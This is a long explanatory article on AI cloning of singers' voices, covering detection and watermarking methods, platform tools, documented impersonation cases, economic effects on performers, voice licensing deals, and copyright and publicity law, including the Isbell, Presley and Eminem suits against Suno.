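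A stricter threshold that flags only 0.1% of real songs would reduce the false alarms to about 50 but would miss more clones. Combining the scores of many clips from one song should also help, since some errors are random. But if heavy reverberation triggers a detector, the same error will occur in every clip of the song.

### Matching an upload to a singer

A service can compare uploads with a register of voices to try to identify the singer whose voice was cloned, which a detector of this kind does not do. *Not All Deepfakes Are Created Equal* (Salvi, Koops and Quinton, 2025) describes such a system, developed at Universal Music Group. The researchers trained a network on 134,826 commercial tracks by 2,000 singers to produce similar embeddings for recordings of the same person. The system averages the embeddings of five ten-second passages from an upload and looks for the closest singer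 in the register. It needs no clones for training, which makes new singers easy to add.

The EER here is the error rate when false matches and missed matches are equally common. It was 4.3% on the company's own collection of real songs, 15.6% on another collection of real songs, 19.2% on real and cloned songs by six artists from social media, and 30.3% on the clips from the 2024 challenge. The EERs were highest, above 30%, on clones from five versions of So-VITS-SVC. Salvi and colleagues listened to those clones and found that many did not sound much like the singer.

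They therefore added a filter that first removes fakes with obvious faults, reasoning that a poor imitation does less harm. The EER fell to 16.8% on the challenge clips and 15.5% on the songs from social media. Some of this improvement is automatic, because the filter removes cases the matcher would get wrong. The argument that those cases matter less is plausible, but it is based on the researchers' own listening, and they recommend a proper listening study.

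*From Real to Cloned Singer Identification* (2024) notes that people often put a cloned voice over a famous instrumental, or one far from the singer's usual style. A network that has learned to associate a singer with a certain kind of backing could miss the voice. A match to a singer's voice is not enough to prove cloning, because the singer's genuine recordings match too.

### Watermarks and protected recordings

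A watermark is a faint pattern that the maker of a singing program adds to everything the program produces, so that a matching decoder can detect it later. If the pattern encodes a particular 32-bit number, an ordinary recording would match it by chance about once in 4.3 billion times. The pattern still has to survive mixing, mastering and compression, which almost every released song goes through. The main limit is that a song without a watermark may come from a program whose maker never added one. Most of the SingFake clones came from open-source software that people can run on their own computers.

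Singers and record companies can also alter recordings before release. The method in *SongBsAb* (2024) adds changes that are meant to be too faint to notice but stop conversion software from reproducing the singer's voice. The backing track helps hide these changes. The method is also meant to protect the lyrics by preventing people from converting the recorded performance into another voice. In the paper's experiments, it protected singers significantly better than AttackVC and AntiFake, two earlier tools of this kind.

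Changes calculated against one conversion model often work against others, but not always, so a protected record may not be safe from software that appears years later. The method also does not protect records already on sale. An established singer has many such records, and a zero-shot system needs only one clip.

### What the platforms use

YouTube is now applying voice matching to singers. On 4 December 2026, Diab (2026) announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* that the company was starting to roll out a tool that scans the site for AI-generated imitations of a participating artist's singing voice. When it finds one, the artist can request removal or leave the video up. Diab gives no error rates for the tool. Because the artist decides, a false match does not remove a video by itself, but somebody has to check each match.

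The tool extends YouTube's system for finding AI-generated faces. In April 2026, YouTube opened that system to celebrities and their agencies, whether or not they have a channel (*Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry*, 2026). Participants must agree to a biometric search. According to YouTube's help page, the company processes the audio of a creator's existing videos and may later ask for a voice sample. YouTube may refuse a removal request because it allows parody and satire, according to Axios (*YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*, 2026).

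Other services have concentrated on songs that are entirely AI-generated. Clubic's *IA dans la musique* (2026), a sponsored article, puts the number reaching Deezer at 75,000 a day. Deezer labels these songs, limits their effect on recommendations and excludes fraudulent plays from royalties. Dent's *Deezer now helps users find AI music on other streaming platforms* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Deezer also began letting people check playlists from other services for AI music. White's *Spotify Gives Artists More Control Over AI Impersonation* (2026) reports that TIDAL is moving to ban fully AI-generated music, while Spotify has given artists more control over impersonation.

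A song that people wrote and played but that has a cloned lead vocal may not count as fully AI-generated. *Melody or Machine* (2025) treats partly artificial songs as a separate category, "mostly fake", in a collection of 130,435 tracks for training and testing detectors. The collection also includes 17,504 covers by human performers, so that a detector cannot do well just by flagging every familiar song in an unfamiliar voice.

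## Effects on performers

An unauthorised AI song can use a singer's name, a singer's voice, or both. In 2025 fans wrote to Luke Temple of the American band Here We Go Magic about a new single, "Water Spring Mountain", which the band had never recorded. The song was AI-generated and sounded nothing like the band, according to Michigan Public (2025). The band's name alone was enough to get it onto Spotify, Tidal and YouTube as their new release.

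Independent musicians usually release songs on streaming services through a distributor, a company that delivers the recording and the artist's name. If an uploader enters the name of an existing band, the song can appear on that band's page while the uploader collects the royalties. Bonk (2026), in *Scammers have been inserting fake songs onto real artist's pages on Spotify*, calls this a loophole. Maiberg (2026), a reporter, tried it himself and found it easy, as he describes in *I Hijacked a Real Artist's Spotify with AI Music*. Inactive bands and dead musicians are common targets, presumably because nobody is watching their pages.

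A cloned voice doesn't need the name. Listeners who recognise the singer will supply it themselves.

### Documented cases

In April 2023 an anonymous musician called Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve". Ghostwriter wrote and sang the song, then used voice conversion to make the vocals sound like Drake and the Weeknd. The song drew about 15 million views on TikTok and 600,000 plays on Spotify before the services removed it, roughly two weeks after release. Universal Music, which releases both singers' records, had already sent takedown requests to YouTube users who imitated Drake, as *Universal Music Group targets AI generated music* describes. Against this song Universal also had an ordinary copyright complaint, because the track contained a producer's spoken signature that apparently came from a real record.

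Ghostwriter later entered the song for a Grammy. The head of the Recording Academy first said it was eligible because a human had written it, then said it was ineligible because nobody had cleared the vocals with the artists or their label. Little money was at stake, since Spotify pays very roughly 0.3 to 0.5 cents a play and 600,000 plays would earn $2,000 to $3,000. The song mattered because it persuaded millions of people that a stranger could release a plausible Drake record.

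Intent is harder to establish for "I Run", a dance track by the British act Haven that spread on TikTok in autumn 2025. Many listeners took the singer for Jorja Smith, a British R&B artist. Streaming services withdrew the track after complaints from the record industry, and Smith's label asked for a share of the income. One of the producers said he had sung the part himself and altered his voice with the music generator Suno. Haven then recorded the vocal again with a human singer, and the new version entered the British chart. A producer who asks a generator for a soulful female voice may get something close to a real singer without naming her, and it is difficult to prove whether the voice was modelled on hers.

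In September 2026, a fake track called "I'm Back" that openly imitated Eminem went viral on YouTube. Tangermann (2026), in *Someone AI-Generated a Completely Fake Eminem Song and It's Going Viral*, found the mimicry painful, but poor quality evidently did not stop people from playing the track, which lasts almost 12 minutes.

Stars have labels that send takedown requests every day, whereas Murphy Campbell, a folk singer from North Carolina, releases her own music. In January 2026 she discovered that somebody had put AI-generated covers of her songs on her Spotify profile. In a separate incident, a user filed copyright claims against her YouTube videos through a distributor's access to YouTube's matching system, although the songs had been in the public domain for over a century. Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026) reports both incidents. OECD's *AI-Generated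 Music Impersonations and Copyright Fraud Target Folk Artist Murphy Campbell* (2026), an automatically written entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that platforms took down some of her own work and that she lost revenue, but gives no figure for the loss.

The Californian reggae band Stick Figure is also independent, but much better known. In late April 2026 "Run Run River" reached number two on Shazam, an app that identifies music, and gathered tens of millions of plays. It was the band's own 2019 recording "Angels Above Me", sped up, with an AI-altered lead vocal and a dance beat. Brown (2026) reports in *‘We were just being ripped off’* that the uploaders earned thousands of dollars and did not credit the band, whose team spent weeks getting copies removed. The AI made the singer less recognisable instead of copying him, so a search for his voice might well have missed the song.

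### Counting the fakes

By the end of September 2026, Sony Music had asked platforms to remove more than 260,000 songs that imitate its artists, including Harry Styles, Adele, Britney Spears, Queen and Michael Jackson. The total was about 135,000 in March and about 75,000 a year before that, according to Music Week's *Sony Music has requested takedowns of more than 135,000 generative AI deepfakes*. Requests therefore rose from about 5,000 to more than 20,000 a month.

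Part of this fourfold increase may come from Sony searching harder. The total also includes songs that imitate an artist's identity in ways other than voice, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Sony busca retirar 260 mil canciones que imitan artistas con IA* (2026), and nobody has disclosed how many songs the platforms removed. But the total covers only one company's artists and only the fakes it found. In *Sony Music will 260.000 KI-Fakes entfernen lassen*, Schwarzkopp (2026) reports Sony's complaint that the same songs keep reappearing after removal.

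Most of the larger numbers count AI music in general, including songs in voices that belong to no real person. Several come from two Deezer announcements, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) and *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026). Spotify's count appears in *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’* (Paul, 2026).

| Figure | What it counts | Subject |
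|---|---|---|
| More than 260,000 requests, to September 2026 | Songs Sony asked platforms to remove | Impersonation, mostly by AI voice or under a false name |
| Nearly 90,000 a day, October 2026 | Fully AI-generated songs reaching Deezer | AI music in general |
| 1–3% | Share of plays on Deezer that go to such songs | AI music in general |
| 57% of 53,000 people | New Deezer users in October 2026 who already had such a song in their playlists | AI music in general |
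| 75 million | Songs Spotify removed as AI "slop" or spam | AI music and spam in general |
| Nearly 25%, or up to €4 billion | Creators' income at risk by 2028 | Forecast for AI in general |
| 69% of 9,000 people | Those who think fully AI-generated music threatens artists' livelihoods | Public opinion |

Sony's takedown requests now average about 700 a day, which is less than 1% of the number of AI songs that Deezer alone receives daily. Clones are therefore probably a small part of AI music, even if Sony finds only a fraction of them. They can still have a large effect on a particular singer, because they concentrate on people who already have an audience. Sony says the fakes deliberately target artists who are promoting a new album, according to BBC's *Sony removes 135,000 ‘deepfakes’ of its artists’ music*. That is when the most people are searching for the artist's name.

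### Streams and fees

Streaming services generally divide a pool of money according to each song's share of the plays, so any extra song slightly reduces what the others earn. On Deezer the average loss is tiny. The company found that up to 85% of the plays of fully AI-generated songs in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone had arranged them to collect royalties, and it does not pay for those. If AI songs have 1–3% of all plays and 15% of these are genuine, they take 0.15–0.45% of the pool, and a singer who would have earned €1,000 loses €1.50 to €4.50. On a service that caught none of the fraud, the singer would lose €10 to €30.

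The fraud can be lucrative even when it imitates no one. In the first criminal case of its kind in the United States, a man pleaded guilty to a scheme in which bots played thousands of AI-generated songs billions of times. Premier Guitar's *Last Call* (2026) describes what is apparently the same scheme, puts its value at $8 million and compares it with what happened to Campbell. Industry executives, who have an interest in the subject, guess that streaming fraud costs up to $2.2 billion a year, but this figure is of little use for judging the effect of cloned voices.

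The forecast that 25% of creators' income is at risk comes from a study for CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for composers and lyricists. It mostly excludes singers who do not write their own songs, and it depends on how good and how popular AI music becomes.

Neither the pool calculation nor Sony's count measures competition from songs that only resemble a singer's work. Hight (2026) reports in *After fighting for independent music careers, they face another obstacle* that Tony Justice has spent nearly two decades building an audience for country songs about trucking, and that AI apps can now produce songs that sound like his. Jason Isbell, a much better-known country and rock singer, alleges with three other musicians that typing his name into Suno produced an imitation called "Paper Bell", with his clear voice and country twang. Houghton (2026)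 reports in *Suno steals Artist Identities, Jason Isbell wants to stop it* that Suno denies trading on anyone's name and says it blocks prompts containing artists' names. Such songs could hurt a specialist like Justice more than a star, since many of his listeners may want a trucking song more than they want him. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require figures on his plays before and after such songs appeared.

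### Session, demo and backing singers

In 2018, Gómez and colleagues expected virtual singers to replace people in some jobs. The most exposed are probably singers the public doesn't know by name, such as demo singers, who record new songs so that songwriters can offer them to stars. Song generators can now produce a demo without any singer. Voice conversion still needs a performer, but the songwriter can sing the demo and convert it to the star's voice, which may make the song easier to sell. One person can also sing six backing parts and convert each to a different timbre.

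A producer who books a session singer wants a good voice that is available when needed, and any good synthetic voice will do, even if it isn't a clone of hers. Music generators and licensed synthetic voices are therefore a bigger threat to session singers than clones are, whereas clones are the bigger threat to stars.

There is little evidence of actual losses, and no count of cancelled sessions seems to exist. The Ipsos survey for Deezer gives an indirect hint. In it, 54% of people found it unacceptable for their favourite artist to make a full track with little human involvement, but 45% found it acceptable for the artist to use AI for producing, mixing or mastering. Listeners may be just as accepting of an AI backing vocal they hardly notice, though the survey did not ask about that.

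American session singers have some protection through their union, SAG-AFTRA. Its Sound Recordings Code, the agreement with the major labels for 2021 to 2026, requires a label to explain the intended use, get clear consent and pay at least a minimum fee before it releases a recording with a digital replica of a performer's voice. The agreement also specifies that words like "artist" and "singer" mean human beings. These terms bind only the companies that signed, and they do not restrict an anonymous uploader or a producer who replaces a singer with a synthetic voice that resembles nobody.

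### Words in a singer's mouth, and songs by the dead

A clone can make a singer appear to say things he would never have said. "Heart on My Sleeve" used cloned voices of Drake and the Weeknd to sing about Selena Gomez, whom the Weeknd had once dated. A year later, in April 2024, Drake himself released "Taylor Made Freestyle", an attack on the rapper Kendrick Lamar that used AI versions of the voices of Snoop Dogg and Tupac Shakur, who was murdered in 1996. Shakur's estate objected to the use of his voice, and to its use against Lamar, a friend of the estate. Drake withdrew the track within about a week.

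The damage in such cases is to reputation, which is hard to measure. Listeners knew that the Shakur verse was fake, so they could not have blamed him for the words, but his estate still objected that Drake had drawn a dead man into a quarrel he knew nothing about. The Hibari Misora performance drew a similar objection, though her heirs had cooperated and the words were harmless.

Dead singers are also exposed to fraud. In 2025 an AI-generated song appeared on the Spotify page of Blaze Foley, a Texan songwriter who died in 1989. His label said the song had nothing to do with his style, and Spotify removed it. Michael Jackson and Freddie Mercury of Queen are also dead, so some of the songs on Sony's list must be new recordings attributed to singers who can no longer disown them.

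### Repaired voices and other languages

The American country singer Randy Travis had a stroke in 2013 that left him barely able to speak or sing. In May 2024 he released "Where That Came From". Another singer, James Dupré, performed the song, and a model trained on 42 of Travis's old vocal tracks replaced Dupré's timbre with Travis's. Travis's long-time producer spent months correcting the result, and Travis approved it. As in any conversion, the phrasing must still be partly Dupré's, but this matters less when the singer accepts the recording as his own.

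Conversion can also make singers sound as if they are singing in a language they don't know. In 2024 Universal released a Spanish version of "Rockin' Around the Christmas Tree" in the voice of Brenda Lee, who had recorded the original in 1958 at the age of 13. A Spanish-speaking vocalist sang it, and a model made the recording sound like the young Lee, who was by then 79 and had agreed to it. In 2023 the South Korean singer Lee Hyun, performing as Midnatt, instead sang "Masquerade" himself in six languages, and software adjusted his pronunciation using recordings of native speakers.

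Travis could not have made his record without voice cloning, and Lee could hardly have sung in her teenage voice. All three projects had the singer's permission and clean recordings from a record company, and each hired a second performer or a group of native speakers. They show what is possible for singers with a label's support. An unknown singer who has lost her voice may have only a few rough recordings, though zero-shot systems make that less of an obstacle than it was.

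### The singer behind a Vocaloid

Singers feared voice cloning before the technology existed. When Crypton Future Media was preparing its Japanese voice libraries in the 2000s, many professional singers refused to take part because they worried that the software would copy their voices. Crypton hired voice actors instead and gave each library a character. Saki Fujita recorded the samples for Hatsune Miku, but the box and concert tickets show Miku's name and picture rather than hers. Zero-G never named the singers behind its Leon and Lola libraries. Some well-known singers did lend their voices, including the Japanese rock singer Gackt, whose library was also represented by a cartoon character.

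The main difference for singers is that Vocaloid companies ask them before using their voices. A Vocaloid singer knows what she is recording, receives a fee, and can negotiate over the use of her name. Buyers must also follow the company's licence. Crypton's licence, for example, lets them publish and sell songs made with the voice, but it forbids lyrics that offend public morals or violate other people's rights, and it requires separate permission for commercial use of the character. A singer cloned from released songs has no contract, no fee and no say over the lyrics, and uploaders often use her real name because it attracts listeners.

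Licensing a voice for Vocaloid also has drawbacks for the singer. Buyers pay for the software once, so a hit song may earn her nothing, although the contracts are private and some may provide for royalties. She cannot approve each song, and she cannot recall a library from thousands of computers if she changes her mind. Recordings made for a fragment library can later be used to train an AI voice, as happened with Synthesizer V, so a singer who agrees to one kind of voice should settle beforehand whether the company may make the other.

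The Hatsune Miku character gives Saki Fujita, who recorded its voice, some protection. A voice assembled from recorded fragments sounds plain and synthetic, so few people would mistake a Miku song for a new single by Fujita. As machine-learned voices sound closer to real singing, a company can no longer rely on poor quality to distinguish the character from the singer.

### Licensing one's own voice

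The American musician Holly Herndon released a clone of her voice, Holly+, in July 2021. Anyone could upload a recording to a website and get it back in her voice. People who wanted to sell the result submitted it for approval to an organisation that governed the voice on her behalf. The maker received half the profit from an approved work, the organisation 40% and Herndon 10%. Herndon argued that other people would clone singers anyway, so a singer does better to offer an official version and set the terms. Holly+ attracted a lot of attention in the art world but few listeners by pop standards.

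In April 2023, days after "Heart on My Sleeve" was taken down, the Canadian singer Grimes offered to let anyone use her voice in return for half the royalties on a successful song. She reserved the right to remove songs with vile lyrics. Her team released conversion software, Elf.Tech, and arranged distribution to streaming services. People submitted a few hundred songs in the first months, but none seems to have become a major hit. On her terms, a song with as many Spotify plays as "Heart on My Sleeve" would have earned her roughly $1,000 to $1,500. Grimes could make the offer because she had no label that needed to agree.

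Artists signed to major labels depend on the deals their labels negotiate. In November 2023 YouTube began testing Dream Track with about a hundred creators. It generated 30-second songs for short videos in the voices of nine consenting singers, including John Legend, Sia and Charli XCX. Universal settled its lawsuit against the music generator Udio in October 2025, and the two announced a licensed service for 2026 that would not let users take their songs elsewhere. A month later Warner Music made agreements with Udio and Suno. Under the Suno agreement, artists decide whether users may generate music with their names, likenesses and voices, Suno replaces its older models with licensed ones, and users need a paid account to download songs.

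Under these agreements, a singer's voice can be used only if she opts in, which is a real improvement on 2023. When announcing them, the companies did not say how many artists had agreed or what they would earn, so it is hard to judge whether licensing will become a meaningful source of income. The industry is also divided. In September 2026, Sony and Universal filed a new lawsuit against Suno, accusing it of using more than 60,000 of their recordings without permission. Suno rejects the accusation.

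Opting in may also be less voluntary than it sounds. A new singer who needs a record deal cannot easily refuse a clause about her voice, whereas an established star can refuse without losing much. Minimum terms like SAG-AFTRA's help with pay but do little to reduce the pressure to agree.

### Covers and impersonators

Some people see little new in voice cloning. Singers have always imitated one another, and tribute acts make a living from it. In the 1960s and 1970s, British budget labels sold albums on which session singers, including Elton John before he was famous, copied current hits as closely as they could. Anyone may record a cover of a released song by paying its writers, and the original singer has no veto. On this view, a clone is just a cover by a very good mimic, and singers who learned their phrasing from others have little reason to complain.

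The comparison with human imitators works best for a fan who converts his own singing for fun and labels it clearly, and less well for most of the cases above. A tribute singer appears under another name, and a listener who wants the original still knows where to find it. The budget albums also paid their imitators, each of whom had to learn the songs. Human mimics could not have produced enough recordings to prompt Sony's 125,000 additional takedown requests in six months. Clones also reproduce timbre, which human mimics copy least well.

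Campbell's case is an especially clear example of copying a singer's voice without taking her songs. Folk singers have passed songs like hers around for generations, and anyone is free to perform them. She did not own the songs or claim to. The uploader copied her voice and put the resulting recordings on Campbell's page, where her listeners expected to find her.

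## A singer's legal rights over a cloned voice

Different laws apply to Murphy Campbell's folk songs and to her voice. Three legal questions arise whenever somebody clones a singer:

- Did the person who built the voice model infringe copyright by copying recordings to train it?
- Does the finished track infringe the copyright in an older recording or song?
- Does imitating the voice wrong the singer, however the imitation was made?

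The record label usually owns the recordings, and the publisher or songwriter usually owns the melody and words. Of the three kinds of rights, only those over the voice itself belong to the singer by default.

### Copying recordings for training

Anyone who turns released songs into a corpus copies them several times. Copyright restricts copying, so American developers rely on fair use, a defence that depends on the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market.

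The early rulings on generative AI concerned books. In June 2025 the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* held that training a language model on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Two days later the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* also ruled for the developer, but warned that training would often be unlawful if the output flooded the market for the originals. A model built to imitate one singer seems harder to defend as fair use than a general one, since its purpose is to produce recordings that could compete with the singer's own.

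European Union law allows copying for data mining if the developer has lawful access and the owner has not reserved the rights. Whether the trained model is itself a copy is less settled. In November 2025 a Munich court held that a language model able to reproduce song lyrics contained copies of them, while the High Court in London held that an image model that stored no images was not an infringing copy. A voice conversion model usually can't reproduce the songs it was trained on, but RVC is a harder case because it also stores features calculated from them.

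### Why copyright permits a sound-alike

Copyright protects works fixed in a recording or on paper. It does not protect a singer's voice itself, because a voice is a capacity to make sounds, including sounds she has not yet recorded.

Under section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act, the owner of a recording controls copies of its actual sounds but has no claim against a new recording made entirely from other sounds, "even though such sounds imitate or simulate those in the copyrighted sound recording". The British budget albums of copied hits would therefore also have been lawful in the United States, provided the label paid the songwriters.

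The rule seems to cover AI clones. In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), two voice actors sued a company that had sold synthetic versions of their voices. A federal judge in New York dismissed the claim that the cloned speech infringed copyright in their recordings, but let their claims under New York's civil rights and consumer protection laws go ahead.

Section 114(b) also affects cloning and sample-based synthesis differently. A fan who cuts a UTAU voicebank out of a singer's CD puts pieces of the original recording into every new song, and they remain the original sounds even when their pitch is shifted. American appeal courts disagree about very short samples. In 2005 the Sixth Circuit required a licence for any sample, whereas in 2016 the Ninth Circuit excused a 0.23-second horn hit in Madonna's "Vogue" because ordinary listeners would not notice the copying. A whole vocal line assembled from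 one singer's records would be much riskier to defend than one horn hit. Someone using a neural network that computes the waveform afresh has a better argument that the sounds are new.

### Midler and Waits

In the 1980s an advertising agency working for Ford asked Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial, and she refused. The agency then hired one of her former backing singers and told the singer to imitate Midler's record as closely as possible. The agency had a licence for the song, so Midler had no copyright claim. California's publicity statute did not help her either, because the commercial used neither her name nor her picture, and the court read "voice" in the statute to mean a person's actual voice.

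In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, let Bette Midler sue under California's judge-made law. It ruled that a seller commits a wrong by deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury awarded her $400,000.

Tom Waits brought a similar case over a Doritos radio advertisement in which another singer copied his rasp. The trial judge told the jury that Waits did not own his style, and that the imitation had to be close enough for people who knew his voice to believe he was singing. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), the appeal court upheld $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages. It also rejected the argument that federal copyright law overrides such claims, because Waits's claim concerned his voice, not a song.

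Both rulings are limited to famous voices, so Campbell might not qualify. They also concern advertisements, whereas a cloned song released as music does not advertise another product.

### One cloned song

Suppose a producer downloads 40 songs by a well-known singer who lives in Nashville and fine-tunes a voice conversion model on them. He writes and sings a new song, converts the vocal to her voice and releases it, all without anyone's permission.

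| Question | Who can complain | Likely answer in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the 40 recordings | Her label, and the owners of the 40 songs | Infringement unless it was fair use |
| The new track | Nobody, if the melody and words are new | No infringement |
| The imitated voice | The singer and, in Tennessee, her label | Unlawful in Tennessee; uncertain under *Midler* because there is no advertisement |

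The copyright claim over training could be expensive for him. American courts can award $750 to $30,000 for each registered work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If each recording counts as a separate work, the range for the 40 recordings is $30,000 to $6 million, though some courts count an album as one work. But the label has to prove that he copied the recordings, which may require a search of his computer. If he had used a zero-shot system, he himself might have copied only one ten-second clip.

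The voice claim avoids that difficulty because it does not depend on how the producer made the imitation, but somebody must show that the voice is recognisably hers. If he had covered one of her hits instead of writing a new song, he would also need a licence from its writers, but the voice claim would be the same.

### Tennessee and the other states

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act has been in force since 1 July 2024. It defines a voice as a sound that people can readily identify with a particular individual, including a simulation of that person's voice. Anyone who makes a singer's voice available to the public, knowing that she has not authorised it, can be liable, even if she is not famous and the voice is not used in an advertisement.

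The act also applies to people who distribute a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's voice without authorisation. An RVC model of one singer, shared online, fits this description well. A general converter like Seed-VC probably doesn't, because it isn't specific to any singer until the user supplies a clip.

Other states offer narrower or different protection. Illinois has covered digital replicas in its publicity law since January 2025. California and New York now do not enforce some contract clauses that allow a digital replica of a performer without reasonably specific terms, if the performer was not represented by a lawyer or union. Singers in states without a replica law must rely on older publicity statutes or on rulings like *Midler*, which do not bind courts outside their jurisdiction.

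The NO FAKES Act would create one national right and require platforms to remove replicas that the person had not licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and one of its sponsors, wants to protect ordinary people as well as artists (Ripon Advance, *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act*, 2026).

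On 30 September, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, single-handedly blocked the bill (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). It had not become law by early December, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

### Europe and Asia

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires labels on synthetic audio. It has applied since 2 August 2026, with a few months' grace for some systems already on the market. Companies that provide generators must mark synthetic audio so that machines can detect it. People who publish a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, unless they are using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. For an evidently artistic work, the notice can be discreet. These rules do little for a singer who objects to the clone itself, because a correctly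 labelled clone complies without her consent.

In 2025, Denmark's government proposed a protection closer to a property right. Its bill would let anyone demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice, and would give performers a separate right against imitations of their performances. It would exempt parody and satire. The bill was due to take effect on 31 March 2026, but it is unclear whether it did so on that date.

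European courts have already applied existing law to cloned voices. In August 2025 a Berlin court ordered a YouTuber to pay a German dubbing actor €4,000 as a notional licence fee for using an AI imitation of his voice in videos that also promoted an online shop. The YouTuber argued that the videos were satire, but the court found that the imitation mainly served his business.

India has the most direct rulings on singers. In *Arijit Singh v. Codible Ventures* (2024), the Bombay High Court ordered several companies to stop offering tools that turned any voice into that of Arijit Singh, a leading Hindi film singer. It made a similar order in 2025 for Asha Bhosle, who had been recording since the 1940s. Both are interim orders, which judges make quickly and before a trial, so they show what a singer can get in an emergency but do less to settle the law.

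In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court awarded 250,000 yuan (about $35,000) to an audiobook narrator whose voice a software company had cloned from her recordings. The company that owned the recordings had passed them to the software company, but the court held that owning them did not include the right to clone her voice. China's Civil Code protects a voice in much the same way as a portrait, and the court extended this protection to a synthetic voice that listeners could identify as hers.

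Japan has no comparable ruling on a singer's voice. Its Supreme Court recognised a right of publicity in 2012, in a case about magazine photographs of the pop duo Pink Lady. The duo lost because the magazine had not used the pictures solely to exploit the duo's appeal. Most Japanese commentators think the right extends to voices.

### Isbell and Lowery against Suno

On 31 August 2026 Jason Isbell, David Lowery of the bands Cracker and Camper Van Beethoven, the blues musician Guy Forsyth and the saxophonist Eduardo Calle sued Suno in federal court in Massachusetts. They want to represent other musicians in a class action. Stereogum's *Jason Isbell, David Lowery, & More Sue Suno* (2026) notes that their claims do not depend on copyright. The musicians ask for an order to stop Suno from using their identities and for damages, including punitive damages, according to ArtistDirect's *Jason Isbell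 Leads Class-Action Lawsuit Against AI Music Generator Suno* (2026).

The musicians allege that Suno stored "voiceprints", which Houghton describes as measurements of pitch contours, formant structure and breath, and that an artist's name works as a key to retrieve them. An Illinois law on biometric data requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint, and provides damages of $1,000 or $5,000. A singer embedding closely fits the musicians' description. A song generator may not have a distinct record for each singer, since its weights can connect a name, a genre and a kind of voice without one. The plaintiffs will probably need access to Suno's system to show whether it stores such records.

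On 3 November, Suno asked the judge to dismiss the case. *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* (Klein, 2026) sets out the main arguments. Suno says that naming a musician to describe a sound is free speech, as when a producer asks for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe". It also says its software replaces names with descriptions, so that "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". Finally, it argues that Congress chose not to protect musical style, so states cannot protect it by other means. The plaintiffs reply that users can get past the filter by putting spaces between the letters of a name.

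Suno also objected that the four musicians could not sue under the laws of states where they did not live, or on behalf of the dead. On 24 November the plaintiffs responded by adding 16 more artists, including the Chicks and the estates of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón and the soul singer Sam Moore. Houghton (2026) reports in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* that the expanded suit relies on the laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico, as well as the Illinois biometric law.

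The next day, Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion in light of the new complaint, which had replaced the one Suno had asked her to dismiss. Houghton presents this as the judge keeping the case alive, but she did not rule on whether the musicians are right. By 9 December Suno had moved to dismiss the new complaint too (Vermeer, 2026, *Suno Asks Court to Dismiss Isbell and Chicks Class Action*).

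The plaintiffs say that entering the name "Franz Nicolay" in Suno still produces folk-punk with accordion, and "Willie Colón" a salsa track with trombone. Suno could produce both from its descriptive tags, and under *Waits* nobody owns a style. The Colón track also had his name in the lyrics, accent included, so the name evidently got past the filter, though it may have reached only the program that writes the lyrics. "Paper Bell", the imitation of Isbell, helps the plaintiffs more because it concerns a voice, provided that listeners who know Isbell would take the voice for his.

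### The Presley and Eminem suits

Two more suits followed on 6 November, both in federal court in Northern California. Elvis Presley's rights holders filed one, and Eminem's publisher, not Eminem himself, filed the other (The Express Tribune, *Elvis Presley rights holders and Eminem’s publisher sue AI music generator Suno*, 2026).

The Presley plaintiffs raise all three questions in one case. They rely on the ELVIS Act for the voice and on copyright for the songs, and they have submitted nearly 50 recorded examples (Henderson, 2026, *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*). They want damages, an injunction and the destruction of unauthorised copies, including those in datasets. Suno again points to its filter for artists' names, and says it also screens uploaded audio and lyrics for misuse.

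According to Loupia (2026), in *Suno fait l'objet de deux nouvelles plaintes pour des imitations présumées*, Eminem's publisher, Eight Mile Style, complains about copied lyrics. In late November it added 108 tracks to its suit. The publisher owns rights in songs and has no evident claim to his voice.

*Elvis & Eminem v. Suno* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) analyzes the two complaints, but ChatGPT wrote the analysis, so its details are less certain. By its count, the Presley suit covers 859 musical works and the original Eminem suit covers 269. At the maximum of $150,000 per work, those 1,128 works would come to about $169 million. Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* reports demands of hundreds of millions of dollars, which presumably include the separate penalties for bypassing copy protection and removing copyright information.

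The analysis also lists a claim under the ELVIS Act's rule on tools, which looks like the weakest part of the Presley case because Suno's main function is to make songs in general. The claim over simulated voices is stronger, especially if Suno's users can still get a recognisable Presley voice without typing his name. The court is in the circuit that decided *Midler* and *Waits*, so the argument that copyright overrides a voice claim will have to overcome *Waits*. The Massachusetts judge in Isbell's case is free to disagree with *Waits*. Neither Californian suit seems to have produced a ruling yet.

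### When the label owns the recordings

Suno says it built its latest model, released in September 2026, from scratch on music licensed by Warner, BMG, Believe and others. If so, the question about training largely disappears for that model. Isbell and the other plaintiffs respond that a label's right to license a recording does not let it license the artist's identity.

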